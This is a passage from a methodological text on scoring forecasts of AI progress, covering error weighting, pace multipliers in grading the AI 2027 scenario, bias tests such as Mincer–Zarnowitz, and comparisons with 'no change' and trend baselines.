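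The forecasts are slightly too high on average if every question counts equally, because four of the seven questions come from benchmark A. They are too low if every benchmark counts equally. If every category counts equally, the mean error is negative but the median is positive, because the median doesn't depend on how large the misses in mathematics were. The mean absolute error (MAE) is between 8 and 10 points under all three weightings. To calculate it, the scorer has to take the absolute value of each error before averaging within a group, rather than waiting until the groups are combined.

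A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group averages. If the average signed error has the same sign in every group, no choice of weights can change the sign of the overall average.

One reason to give some questions less weight is that they repeat each other. Under the formula for the effective number of tasks, four questions whose errors have correlation ρ count as 4/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones. This is four when ρ is 0, which gives each question equal weight, and one when ρ is 1, which gives each benchmark equal weight. If the benchmarks are otherwise independent, the overall error in the example is negative when ρ exceeds about 0.09. Four companies' scores on the same test would surely be more correlated than that, so equal weight per question is hard to justify here.

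The other reason is importance. A reader may care more about programming than about mathematics, and statistics can't settle how much more.

The ME for the four benchmarks with percentage scores in the AI Digest survey is less sensitive to these choices. With equal weights, it is −6.55 points. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench Verified and Cybench clearly relevant to AI research, but finds the relevance of OSWorld and FrontierMath more debatable. The ME is −6.45 points for the first pair and −6.65 for the second, so changing the relative weight of the pairs has little effect. Weighting each benchmark by its number of respondents gives −6.2 points.

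Counting every test problem equally would change the result more. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, OSWorld 361 and Cybench 40. The average error is −8.5 points if the three benchmarks are weighted equally, but −2.0 if they are weighted by number of problems, because Cybench, which has the largest error, then gets only 4% of the weight. Weighting by problems makes little sense, since the number of problems in a benchmark has little to do with the importance of the skill it tests.

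### The pace-of-progress multiplier

Weighting matters more in the grading of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimates a "pace of progress" multiplier for each numerical prediction. A value of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, 2 that it was twice as fast, and 0.5 that it was half as fast.

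For a quantity that starts at s, a simple version of such a multiplier is

pace = (y − s) / (f − s) = 1 − e / (f − s)

where f is the forecast, y the outcome and e the signed error. If the forecast was for a rise, a pace below 1 means that the forecast was too high. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the pace in percentage points was 0.19. The same formula gives these results for the survey:

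| Benchmark | Predicted gain (points) | Actual gain (points) | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 25.9 | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 27 | 47 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 38 | 38.7 | 1.02 |

The multiplier is easy to understand, but unlike the signed error, it depends on the starting value. The survey used 55% as the starting score on SWE-bench Verified. During the survey, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, which Binksmith and colleagues did not count because the model had five attempts at each problem. Starting from 71.7% would reduce the multiplier from 0.78 to 0.56, even though the forecast and the outcome would be the same.

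The size of the error also depends on how the scorer measures growth. The survey predicted that revenue would rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but it rose to $30.4 billion. Revenue therefore grew 2.3 times as fast as predicted when measured in dollars, but 1.5 times as fast when measured in doublings.

### Categories or single predictions

The graders' main estimate is that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without grouping by category, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

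The gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53% for the overall mean to be 75%.

The graders prefer categories because they don't want forecasts of computing power to dominate. Most of their uncertainty about the future is about how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI systems, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason to give less weight to the seven predictions about computing power. Another is that these predictions are redundant, since a delay in building data centres could affect several of them at once.

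Neither reason shows that the categories deserve equal weight. If there were five categories, equal weighting would reduce computing power's share of the total weight from 47% to 20% and raise the share of a category with a single prediction from 7% to 20%. A poor estimate in that small category could therefore distort the overall result about three times as much as before.

The graders published both sets of averages and a spreadsheet of the individual grades, so readers can try other weights. Their preferred method makes the scenario look less accurate, which is evidence that they didn't choose it to make themselves look good. But they had also come to expect slower progress since publishing the scenario, and a low figure fits that view.

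The choice affects the dates that people draw from the exercise. In the scenario, AI takes over programming in about March 2027, 14 months after the start of 2026. At 84% of the scenario's pace, reaching that milestone would take about 17 months, until May 2027. At 58%, it would take about 24 months, until January 2028. AI Futures Project expects a somewhat later date than this calculation gives, because it thinks growth in computing power and in the number of researchers will slow.

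### What the category scores contain

Errors can cancel within a category as well as between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach that valuation in June. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, Eli Lifland, one of the graders, explained that the category's score of 80% was the average of 44% for valuation and more than 100% for revenue. The revenue score must have been about 116%, so the average is far from both scores.

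AI software R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research, had the lowest score, at 17%. The blog's author considered it the most important part of the forecast because the scenario's later events depend on AI accelerating its own development. If uplift was one of five categories with an average of 65%, the other four averaged 77%, which would be the overall pace without uplift. Giving uplift half the total weight would lower the overall pace to 47%.

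Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading. They had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the scenario's starting date but still measured progress from the old, higher estimate. (Lifland's reply at one point describes the pace as 17% slower than predicted, which would be a score of 83%, but both men are explaining why the score is so low.)

The choice of starting value can greatly change the measured pace of progress. Suppose the scenario started with an uplift of 1.25 and predicted 1.5 by the end of the year. The authors later decide that the true starting value was 1.05 and the year-end value 1.3. Measured from the old starting value, uplift rose by 0.05 instead of 0.25, or 20% of the predicted pace. Measured from the revised one, it rose by 0.25, as predicted, but the forecast of the year-end level was still 0.2 too high. A scorer should report the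 errors in growth and level separately, because someone estimating how soon AI could transform research needs both.

The uplift figures are also uncertain. METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. In a later survey, however, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project said in a reply to readers that it wished it had better estimates and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

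The score for METR's time horizon, here the length of coding task that AI systems complete 80% of the time, depends on which forecast the graders use. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the graph that the authors originally shared, which contained an error. The central trajectory is a fair choice for judging the model. But readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so a record of published forecasts should include it.

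### Revisions during 2026

The estimate rose in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the choice of metrics and averaging method.

Part of the change may come from differences in which predictions were graded. AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It had also split uplift into two estimates, one for publicly available AI and one for the companies' internal systems. Removing a slow prediction raises the average pace even if no individual pace has changed. For example, paces of 20%, 60% and 100% average 60%, but without the first they average 80%. To separate real acceleration from such effects, a scorer can calculate the change using only the predictions that appear in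 both gradings.

There was some real acceleration. A few months after the first grading, Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend and revenue had moved further ahead.

In November, the indicator that had scored lowest appeared to move ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

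METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. The estimate also concerns one company's progress, measured by well-specified tests, so it doesn't directly update the 17%.

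In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success. That length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicted. The scenario would seem too cautious if all the weight went to METR's estimate, and much too aggressive if it all went to Naam's data.

### Averaging ratios

Averaging multipliers with equal weights can also mislead, as it can with ratios of forecasts to outcomes. If one indicator moves at 0.5 times the predicted pace and another at 2 times, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, so progress seems to be 25% faster than predicted. The same indicators take 2 and 0.5 times the predicted time to reach a given level. Those ratios also average 1.25, so progress seems to need 25% more time than predicted.

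Averaging the logs of the ratios and exponentiating the result avoids the contradiction. This gives the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product. Here it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, and it stays at 1 when both ratios are inverted.

The arithmetic mean of the paces still measures how much of the planned progress happens in a fixed period, if the indicators deserve equal weight. The arithmetic mean of the times measures the average delay. The geometric mean is safer when there is no reason to prefer either.

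The geometric mean fails when a pace is zero or negative. AI Futures Project's August grading included a measure of public attention to AI that showed no progress, which was the scenario's biggest error. A pace of zero would make the geometric mean zero, however accurate the other predictions were. Using the median or reporting the item separately can avoid this problem.

For the survey's four benchmarks, the arithmetic mean of the paces is 1.22, the geometric mean 1.17 and the median 1.19. The choice of average hardly matters because none of the ratios is extreme. By all three, benchmark scores rose faster than the survey's respondents expected, while overall progress that year fell well short of the forecast in *AI 2027*. These results are compatible because the forecasts and the things they predicted differed. Both forecasts included SWE-bench Verified, and both were too high for it.

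### Opposite biases in the Metaculus tournament

An earlier set of AI forecasts shows how pooling can hide two biases. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting website Metaculus to run a tournament with prize money for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023.

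Taken together, the forecasts showed no evidence of bias. Prieto checked this by looking at where each outcome fell within the range of values that Metaculus had considered possible. He then divided the questions into four categories:

| Category | Example | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
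| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The forecasters underestimated models' benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and research output. The difference between benchmarks and the two categories with clear overestimates was statistically significant. A reader who saw only the pooled result might have concluded that the forecasts of AI progress were about right.

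Prieto had to reverse the scale for some questions before pooling them. Some benchmarks measure perplexity, which falls as a language model gets better at predicting text, so a forecast that was too high underestimated progress. Without the reversal, signed errors from a consistent bias can cancel out when pooled.

Scorers can disagree about how much the overestimates should count. Prieto doubts that some of the measures are very informative about AI. The fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some have no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers rely on. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. If a scorer gave these questions no weight, the main finding would be that forecasters underestimated AI. Giving less weight to computing power makes the Metaculus forecasts look more cautious and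 the *AI 2027* forecasts look more aggressive.

Smaller groups can also have too few questions to analyze. In an earlier Metaculus series of AI questions, run in late 2019 and early 2020, 34 questions had outcomes. Prieto again found no overall bias but could not say anything useful about separate categories. Most of the tournament's forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the pattern may not hold for later years.

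### Groups of forecasters

Opposite errors can also cancel between groups of people who forecast the same task, as they did on FrontierMath. The median of all the survey's forecasts missed by only 0.7 points, but according to Epoch AI, the median before OpenAI announced o3 was around 30% below the outcome and the median afterward was around 10% above it.

These figures must be percentage points, because a forecast 30% below the 40.7% outcome in relative terms would be about 28%, and the earlier median was lower than o3's score of 24%. The earlier median was therefore around 11% and the later one around 51%.

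The pooled median is the value with half of all the forecasts below it, not an average of the two group medians. If a third of the FrontierMath forecasts came before the announcement, as in the survey as a whole, and 90% of those were below 40%, then about 30% of the later ones must also have been below 40%. The pooled median could therefore be 40% even if few people in either group expected a score near that.

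The two groups of forecasts were also based on different information. People making the early forecasts had to anticipate a jump in mathematical ability, and they did badly. Those making the later forecasts were extrapolating from a jump they had just seen. Epoch AI thinks they overreacted slightly, though the change of tester may account for part of the overshoot.

Some ways of grouping respondents show no clear difference in their scores. Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The first group made more aggressive forecasts on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but the two groups' average scores on the benchmark questions differed only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

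### Setting the weights in advance

With enough possible groupings, a scorer who has seen the errors can usually find one that supports a favoured conclusion. To prevent this, the scorer should write the scoring plan before any outcomes are known. The plan should list the groups, the weight of each, the direction that counts as faster progress, the unit and the starting values. It should also specify whether the overall figure will be a mean or a median, and what happens to the weight of a question that never gets an outcome. If a group of respondents may learn something important partway through, the plan should specify whether their forecasts will count separately.

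The results should include the ME, the MAE and the number of tasks for each group. Alongside the planned overall figure, the scorer can show the figure recalculated with equal weight per question, with equal weight per category, and with each category left out in turn. Changing the plan after the outcomes are known may be sensible, for example if a measure turns out to be faulty, but the report should still include the original calculation.

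A group's break-even weight is the share of the total weight at which the overall ME is zero, so it shows how easily a change of weights could reverse the sign. If the group's average error is +a and that of all the other tasks is −b, the break-even weight is b/(a + b). For the survey, a is 7.1 for SWE-bench Verified and b is 11.1 for the other three benchmarks. The forecasts would be too high on average only if SWE-bench Verified had more than 61% of the weight, and with equal weights per benchmark it has 25%. In the invented table, the break-even weight for benchmark A is only 51%, and equal weight per question already gives that benchmark 57%.

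## Testing for bias and comparing with a simple baseline

The average error is negative under most weightings of the survey's four benchmarks, but that doesn't show that respondents tended to forecast too low. A statistical test compares the average error with how much the errors vary from task to task.

### Testing the average error

The usual test divides the mean signed error (ME) by its standard error, an estimate of how much ME would vary between sets of n tasks:

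standard error = s / √n

t = ME / standard error

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors, calculated with n − 1 instead of n. The survey's errors were +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points, so s is 12.1, the standard error is 6.0 and t is −6.55/6.0, or −1.08. An unbiased forecaster would get a t at least this far from zero about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the bias is −6.55 ± 3.18 × 6.0, or about −26 to +13 points. (The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96 because four errors give only a rough idea of the spread.)

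The interval includes both a strong tendency to underestimate progress and a considerable tendency to overestimate it, so the test doesn't show that the forecasts were unbiased either. With this spread, the average of four errors would have to be more than 19 points from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true bias were −6.55 points, a scorer would need about 29 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

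A sign test counts only the directions of the errors. Three of the four forecasts were too low. If each error is equally likely to go either way, at least three of four will go the same way 62.5% of the time. All four will go the same way one time in eight. A sign test needs at least six tasks to reach significance at the 5% level.

The sign test doesn't need a common unit, so it can cover all seven of the survey's numerical questions. Five forecasts were too low, and the two for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were too high. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time.

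The test has a weakness: it counts the miss of 0.7 points on FrontierMath as heavily as the miss of 20 on Cybench. The RE-Bench miss was also tiny, and results on the two missing problems could have reversed its sign. The split would then have been four to three, the most even possible. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the misses by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. For the four benchmarks with percentage scores, it gives a p-value of 0.375, close to the t-test's 0.36.

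### Errors that agree

All three tests assume that the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, the ordinary standard error is too small, because s measures only how much they differ from one another. An unexpected event that shifts every error by 5 points changes ME by 5 points but leaves s unchanged.

If every error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average value of s² is only σ²(1 − ρ). Comparing this with the earlier formula for the variance of ME shows that the true standard error exceeds the ordinary one by a factor of about

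√([1 + (n − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ))

For four tasks with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.65, which raises the survey's standard error to 10 points and widens the confidence interval to about −38 to +25. For 25 tasks the factor is 3.4, and a t-test at the 5% level would give a false positive more than half the time if there were no bias. The effective number of tasks can't exceed 3.3 at this correlation, so adding tasks from the same year would not solve the problem.

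Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem either, because their errors on a question all depend on the same outcome. According to Epoch AI, 378 people answered the question on SWE-bench Verified. Treating their signed errors as 378 separate observations would give a very small standard error, but if a company had released a better programming model in December 2025, all of those errors would have fallen by the same amount.

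The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7.1 points too high for the end of 2025, and the *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was 10.5 points too high for the middle of that year. This agreement is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because both forecasts concern one benchmark in one year and AI Futures Project was involved in both.

Forecasters can also rely on the same reasons. Some survey respondents argued that programming problems suit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others expected scores to rise quickly from o3's 72% towards 90%. Some of the more cautious respondents were apparently still reasoning from 55%, because the organisers didn't add the o3 score to the questionnaire until several weeks after it opened. Their forecasts should have lowered the median, but it was still too high.

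Epoch AI thinks the arguments for fast progress are broadly correct. It is slightly puzzled that scores didn't end up closer to 90%, but says this may be due to chance. It advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to this miss. That seems right, because this is only one outcome, however many people forecast it.

Economists have longer records to check. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983), a working paper on quarterly surveys of American forecasters since 1968, reports that the forecasters strongly tended to underestimate inflation. Repeated misses are better evidence of bias than many people's misses on one occasion, although several years of underestimates could still result from a single unexpected period of high inflation.

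### Bias that depends on the forecast

A forecaster may be too optimistic about benchmarks that models have nearly solved and too pessimistic about hard ones. Suppose the forecasts for three benchmarks are 10%, 50% and 90%, and the outcomes are 20%, 50% and 80%. The errors are −10, 0 and +10, so ME is zero and a t-test detects no bias. Yet the forecaster could have got all three right by moving each forecast a quarter of the way towards 50%.

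Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that can detect this. The scorer plots each outcome against its forecast and fits a straight line by least squares:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, the outcomes match the forecasts on average at every level. In the example, a is 12.5 and b is 0.75. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts exaggerate the differences between tasks, and a slope above 1 means that they understate them. The intercept isn't itself the bias. Since the line passes through the averages,

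ME = (1 − b) × (mean forecast) − a

In the example, this is 0.25 × 50 − 12.5, or 0. ME is zero whenever the two terms are equal, however far the slope is from 1.

Mincer and Zarnowitz found such a case in forecasts of American companies' spending on plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts averaged $32.0 billion and the outcomes $32.6 billion, and a t-test showed no significant bias. But the line fitted to outcomes against forecasts had a slope of 0.605, significantly below 1 at the 10% level. According to that line, a forecast of $40 billion was about $2.5 billion too high on average, and a forecast of $25 billion was about $3.4 billion too low.

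They first test the intercept and slope together, with a = 0 and b = 1 as the joint hypothesis, and test the bias and the slope separately if the data reject it. They also split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = ME² + (1 − b)² × (variance of the forecasts) + variance of the residuals

Adding a constant to every forecast can remove the first part, and rescaling the forecasts can remove the second. The third remains after the best straight-line correction. For spending on plant and equipment, the shares were 4%, 44% and 52%.

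For the survey's four benchmarks, the fitted line is

outcome = 19.4 + 0.80 × forecast

The three parts of the mean squared error are 42.9, 12.2 and 97.3, so the slope accounts for only 8% of it. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −1.0 to 2.6, and the joint test gives a p-value of 0.64. Correcting the forecasts with the line would also make at least two of them worse. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified would rise from 88% to 89.3%, when the outcome was 80.9%, and the forecast for FrontierMath would rise from 40% to 51.2%, when the outcome was 40.7%. The survey's only forecast that was too high was for the benchmark closest to being solved, but its forecast for the hardest benchmark was almost exactly right. There is therefore little support here for the idea that respondents were too high on easy benchmarks and too low on hard ones.

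Scorers looking for such a pattern should sort the tasks by forecast, not by outcome. Suppose a forecaster predicts 50% on two benchmarks, and the outcomes are 40% and 60%. Sorting by outcome makes the forecasts look too high on the hard benchmark and too low on the easy one, even though the forecaster didn't distinguish between them. This happens because it puts the unlucky results in one group and the lucky ones in the other. Mincer and Zarnowitz use the forecast as the explanatory variable because it is available before the outcome.

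A slope below 1 can arise without any special optimism about easy benchmarks. If someone adds random noise to forecasts that had a slope of 1, the slope falls to

(variance of the original forecasts) / (variance of the original forecasts + variance of the noise)

Adding noise with a quarter of the forecasts' original variance reduces the slope to 0.8. The highest forecasts are then high partly because of the noise, so they tend to be too high.

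The limits of the scale can have a similar effect on medians. Suppose the outcome on a nearly solved benchmark is equally likely to be 95%, 90% or 70%. The correct median forecast is 90%, but the average outcome is 85%, so correct medians will be 5 points too high on average. On a benchmark where scores are close to zero, the long tail is above the median instead, and correct medians tend to be too low. The survey's forecasts are medians, so a slope slightly below 1 would not prove that respondents made a mistake.

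### Comparison with "no change"

None of these tests shows whether an average miss of 10 points is good. That depends on how hard the outcomes were to predict, which a scorer can gauge by applying a simple rule to the same tasks. The simplest rule is "no change", which repeats the score at the time of the forecast. The relative MAE is the forecasts' mean absolute error (MAE) divided by the rule's:

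relative MAE = MAE of the forecasts / MAE of the baseline

A value below 1 means that the forecasts beat the rule. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so "no change" has two versions. The starting scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath before the announcement, and 71.7% and 24% after it.

| Benchmark | Survey's miss | "No change" from scores after o3 | Ratio | "No change" from scores before o3 | Ratio |
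|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 | 9.2 | 0.77 | 25.9 | 0.27 |
| Cybench | 20 | 47 | 0.43 | 47 | 0.43 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 | 48.1 | 0.26 | 48.1 | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 38.7 | 0.02 |
| MAE | 10.1 | 30.3 | 0.33 | 39.9 | 0.25 |

The survey's mean absolute error (MAE) was a third of the error from a "no change" forecast based on the later scores, and a quarter of the error from one based on the earlier scores. The later scores give the stricter comparison, but about a third of the respondents answered too early to have known them. If the earlier scores get a third of the weight, the relative MAE is about 0.30.

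On SWE-bench Verified alone, the choice of baseline matters much more. Someone who repeated o3's score would have missed by 9.2 points, only 2.1 points more than the survey did. Someone who repeated the 55% that the questionnaire first listed would have missed by 18.8 points more than the survey.

A scorer can also test the survey's advantage over the baseline by subtracting the survey's miss from the baseline's on each benchmark. With the later scores, the differences are 2.1, 27, 35.5 and 16 points. They average 20.2 with a standard error of 7.2, which gives a t of 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.07. These four tasks come close to showing that the respondents beat "no change", but they can't show whether the respondents were biased. The warning about shared causes applies here too, because a year of slow progress would have helped "no change" on every benchmark.

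### Harder baselines

A "no change" forecast is easy to beat when people are forecasting a record. The best score so far can't go down on an unchanged test, so "no change" is the lowest possible outcome. Anyone who expects roughly the right amount of progress will do better. A relative MAE of 0.33 therefore shows that respondents foresaw substantial progress, but they may have known only the existing trend.

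A baseline that extends the trend is harder to beat. Mincer and Zarnowitz compared business forecasts with extrapolations of each series' own history because such methods are quick and cheap. They also pointed out that most forecasters rely on extrapolation to some degree, so part of a forecaster's error comes from the extrapolation.

On the revenue question, whether the survey beats the baseline depends on which baseline is used. The median forecast missed by $14.4 billion, and repeating the questionnaire's starting figure of $4.7 billion would have missed by $25.7 billion, so the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's is 0.56. The ratio rises to 0.88 if the baseline triples the starting figure, and to 1.29 if it triples Epoch AI's later estimate of $6.4 billion. A person with the right starting figure and a simple rule would therefore have beaten the survey.

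A trend might also have done better on Cybench, where Epoch AI thinks forecasts were low partly because people judged the exercises to be hard instead of extrapolating. But benchmarks have no single trend to extend. On RE-Bench, respondents who extrapolated made different forecasts, apparently because they used different data or methods. A straight line through the two SWE-bench Verified scores from late 2024, 55% and 71.7%, would have passed 100% early in 2025. A trend in log-odds would have stayed below 100%, but a scorer would still have to decide how many past records to include. Anyone extrapolating by release date has to make these choices before the outcomes are known.

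Extrapolating a trend sometimes gives a larger error than forecasting no change. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's account of the survey expected in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations of benchmark progress based on the little data available. That forecast would have missed by 34.3 points, about twice the error from repeating o3's score. He suspects he read too much into the sudden jump from 2% to about 25%.

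Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, show how a method's advantage over a baseline shrinks as the baseline improves. They collected the sizes, training data and design choices of 92 published language models and trained a statistical method to predict the models' benchmark scores. The table compares the method's MAE, in percentage points, with that of three baselines on four benchmarks. The first baseline predicts the median score of the other models. The second fits a line to the logarithms of model size and amount of training data. The third uses the same kind of statistical method but gives it only model size and amount of training data.

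| Benchmark | Median score | Log-linear trend | Size and data only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| LAMBADA | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

On HellaSwag, the full method's relative MAE is 0.26 against the median, 0.74 against the trend and 0.81 against size and data alone. Only the last ratio measures what the extra information about the models contributed. The table also shows that a small MAE can be unimpressive when the models' scores are close together, as they were on TruthfulQA. The full method had its smallest MAE on that test, but its relative MAE against the median was 0.62, the worst of the four. Liu and colleagues tested their method on models held back from the same collection, most of them similar in scale to the ones it had learned from. The results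 are therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict larger, future models.

### Averaging comparisons across series

The survey's relative MAE divides one average by another, which is possible because the four benchmarks share a unit. Forecasters with thousands of series in different units have to calculate a ratio for each series and then combine the ratios, and they have argued for decades about how to do it.

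Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, tested six error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series, mostly economic. Some of these measures used the relative absolute error, which is a forecast's absolute error divided by that of a "no change" forecast. If the forecast is 120, the "no change" forecast is 105 and the outcome is 115, the relative absolute error is 5/10, or 0.5.

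They split the series into five groups and used each measure to rank up to 13 forecasting methods within every group. A reliable measure should give similar rankings in different groups. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.20 for RMSE, compared with 0.50 for the mean percentage error, 0.53 for the geometric mean of the relative errors and 0.58 for their median. It was highest, at 0.70, for the share of series on which a method beat a forecast of "no change". For annual forecasts one year ahead, they calculated that RMSE would need 170 series to be as reliable as that share was with 18.

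RMSE did badly because a few series with large numbers can dominate it. Armstrong and Collopy cite an earlier finding that 5 of the 1,001 series in a forecasting competition determined its RMSE rankings. This problem matters much less for benchmark scores, which all lie between 0% and 100%. The share of wins is also flawed, because it counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median relative error for choosing between methods with few series, and the geometric mean for adjusting a single method. They warned that relative errors are a poor guide to practical decisions, because a reduction in error from 40 to 20 counts the same as one from 10 to 5.

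Relative errors also become enormous when "no change" is almost right. Armstrong and Collopy dealt with this by replacing ratios above 10 with 10 and those below 0.01 with 0.01. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, considered the problem more fundamental. Many real series contain consecutive values that are equal, so the miss of "no change" is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. They proposed dividing each miss by the average size of past changes instead:

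scaled error = |f − y| / (average absolute change from one period to the next in the past data)

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average of these values. If a benchmark's record stood at 20%, 24%, 30% and 35% in successive quarters, the average change was 5 points, and a forecast that misses by 10 points has a scaled error of 2. The denominator is zero only if the past data never changed. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports the proposal because MASE fits the standard statistical tests of whether two methods are equally accurate, while several other measures don't.

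A scaled error above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast was less accurate than predicting no change. The denominator in the example measures changes over one quarter, and forecasting a year ahead is harder. New benchmarks also have too little history for a reliable scaled error. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, so a scaled error would have depended almost entirely on that one jump.

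Davydenko and Fildes object to the way MASE averages. When every forecast looks the same distance ahead, they show, MASE is a weighted arithmetic mean of the ratios between the forecasts' MAE and the baseline's in each series. As with the pace multipliers, ratios of 0.5 and 2 would average 1.25, which here makes the baseline look better. They propose a geometric mean of the ratios, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts:

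average relative MAE = exp[(n₁ ln r₁ + … + nₘ ln rₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ)]

Here rᵢ is the ratio for series i, nᵢ is its number of forecasts and m is the number of series.

Their own data cover 412 products of a consumer-goods manufacturer, whose experts had adjusted the sales forecasts produced by its software. Whether the adjustments appeared to help depended on the measure. They raised the mean percentage error from 48% to 57%, but reduced the error by 10% as measured by the average relative MAE. MASE also showed an improvement overall, but none for the upward adjustments, for which the geometric mean showed a 4% improvement.

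However, the geometric mean is a poor choice for the survey. Davydenko and Fildes acknowledge that with one forecast per series, their measure becomes the geometric mean of relative errors that Armstrong and Collopy tested, and that it fails when a forecast has no error. With the later starting scores, the survey's four ratios have an arithmetic mean of 0.38, a median of 0.34 and a geometric mean of 0.25. The geometric mean is low mainly because the forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect. It would have been 0.31 if the FrontierMath outcome had been 42% instead of 40.7%, and zero if the outcome had been exactly 40%, matching the forecast, whatever happened on the other three benchmarks.

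Researchers continue to propose alternatives, such as the bounded measure in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, by Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, which aims to resist extreme values. For a few benchmarks in the same unit, the ratio of the two MAEs, here 0.33, is easier to defend. It still works when one forecast is exactly right, and it doesn't shrink large misses. The four separate ratios should appear with it, because the combined ratio doesn't show the narrow margin on SWE-bench Verified.

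### Predicting scores from descriptions

A forecast of "no change" needs an earlier score, so the simplest baseline for a benchmark that nobody has run is the average score on other benchmarks. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether forecasters can improve on that baseline when given only a written description of the test. The researchers collected 2,290 descriptions from published papers, along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and removed test names and results from the descriptions.

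In one trial, seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 scores. Their MAE was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the mean score every time, so their relative MAE was 0.90. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the outcomes. Park and colleagues treat the trial as exploratory. The 140 predictions are also not fully independent, since a student who expects too much of AI models will tend to predict too high a score on all 20.

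The baseline is stricter than it looks because, in the study's main tests, the mean was calculated from the outcomes that the forecasters had to predict, which nobody could have known in advance. GPT-5 still clearly beat the baseline, with an MAE of 14.7 against 21.4 on papers from 2023 and 2024 and a correlation of 0.69.

Some language models had a correlation similar to the students' but larger errors than a baseline that always predicts the mean. On the same papers, Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.44 and an MAE of 22.4. On papers from 2025, its correlation was almost the same, at 0.43, but its MAE was 19.5, lower than the baseline's 23.0.

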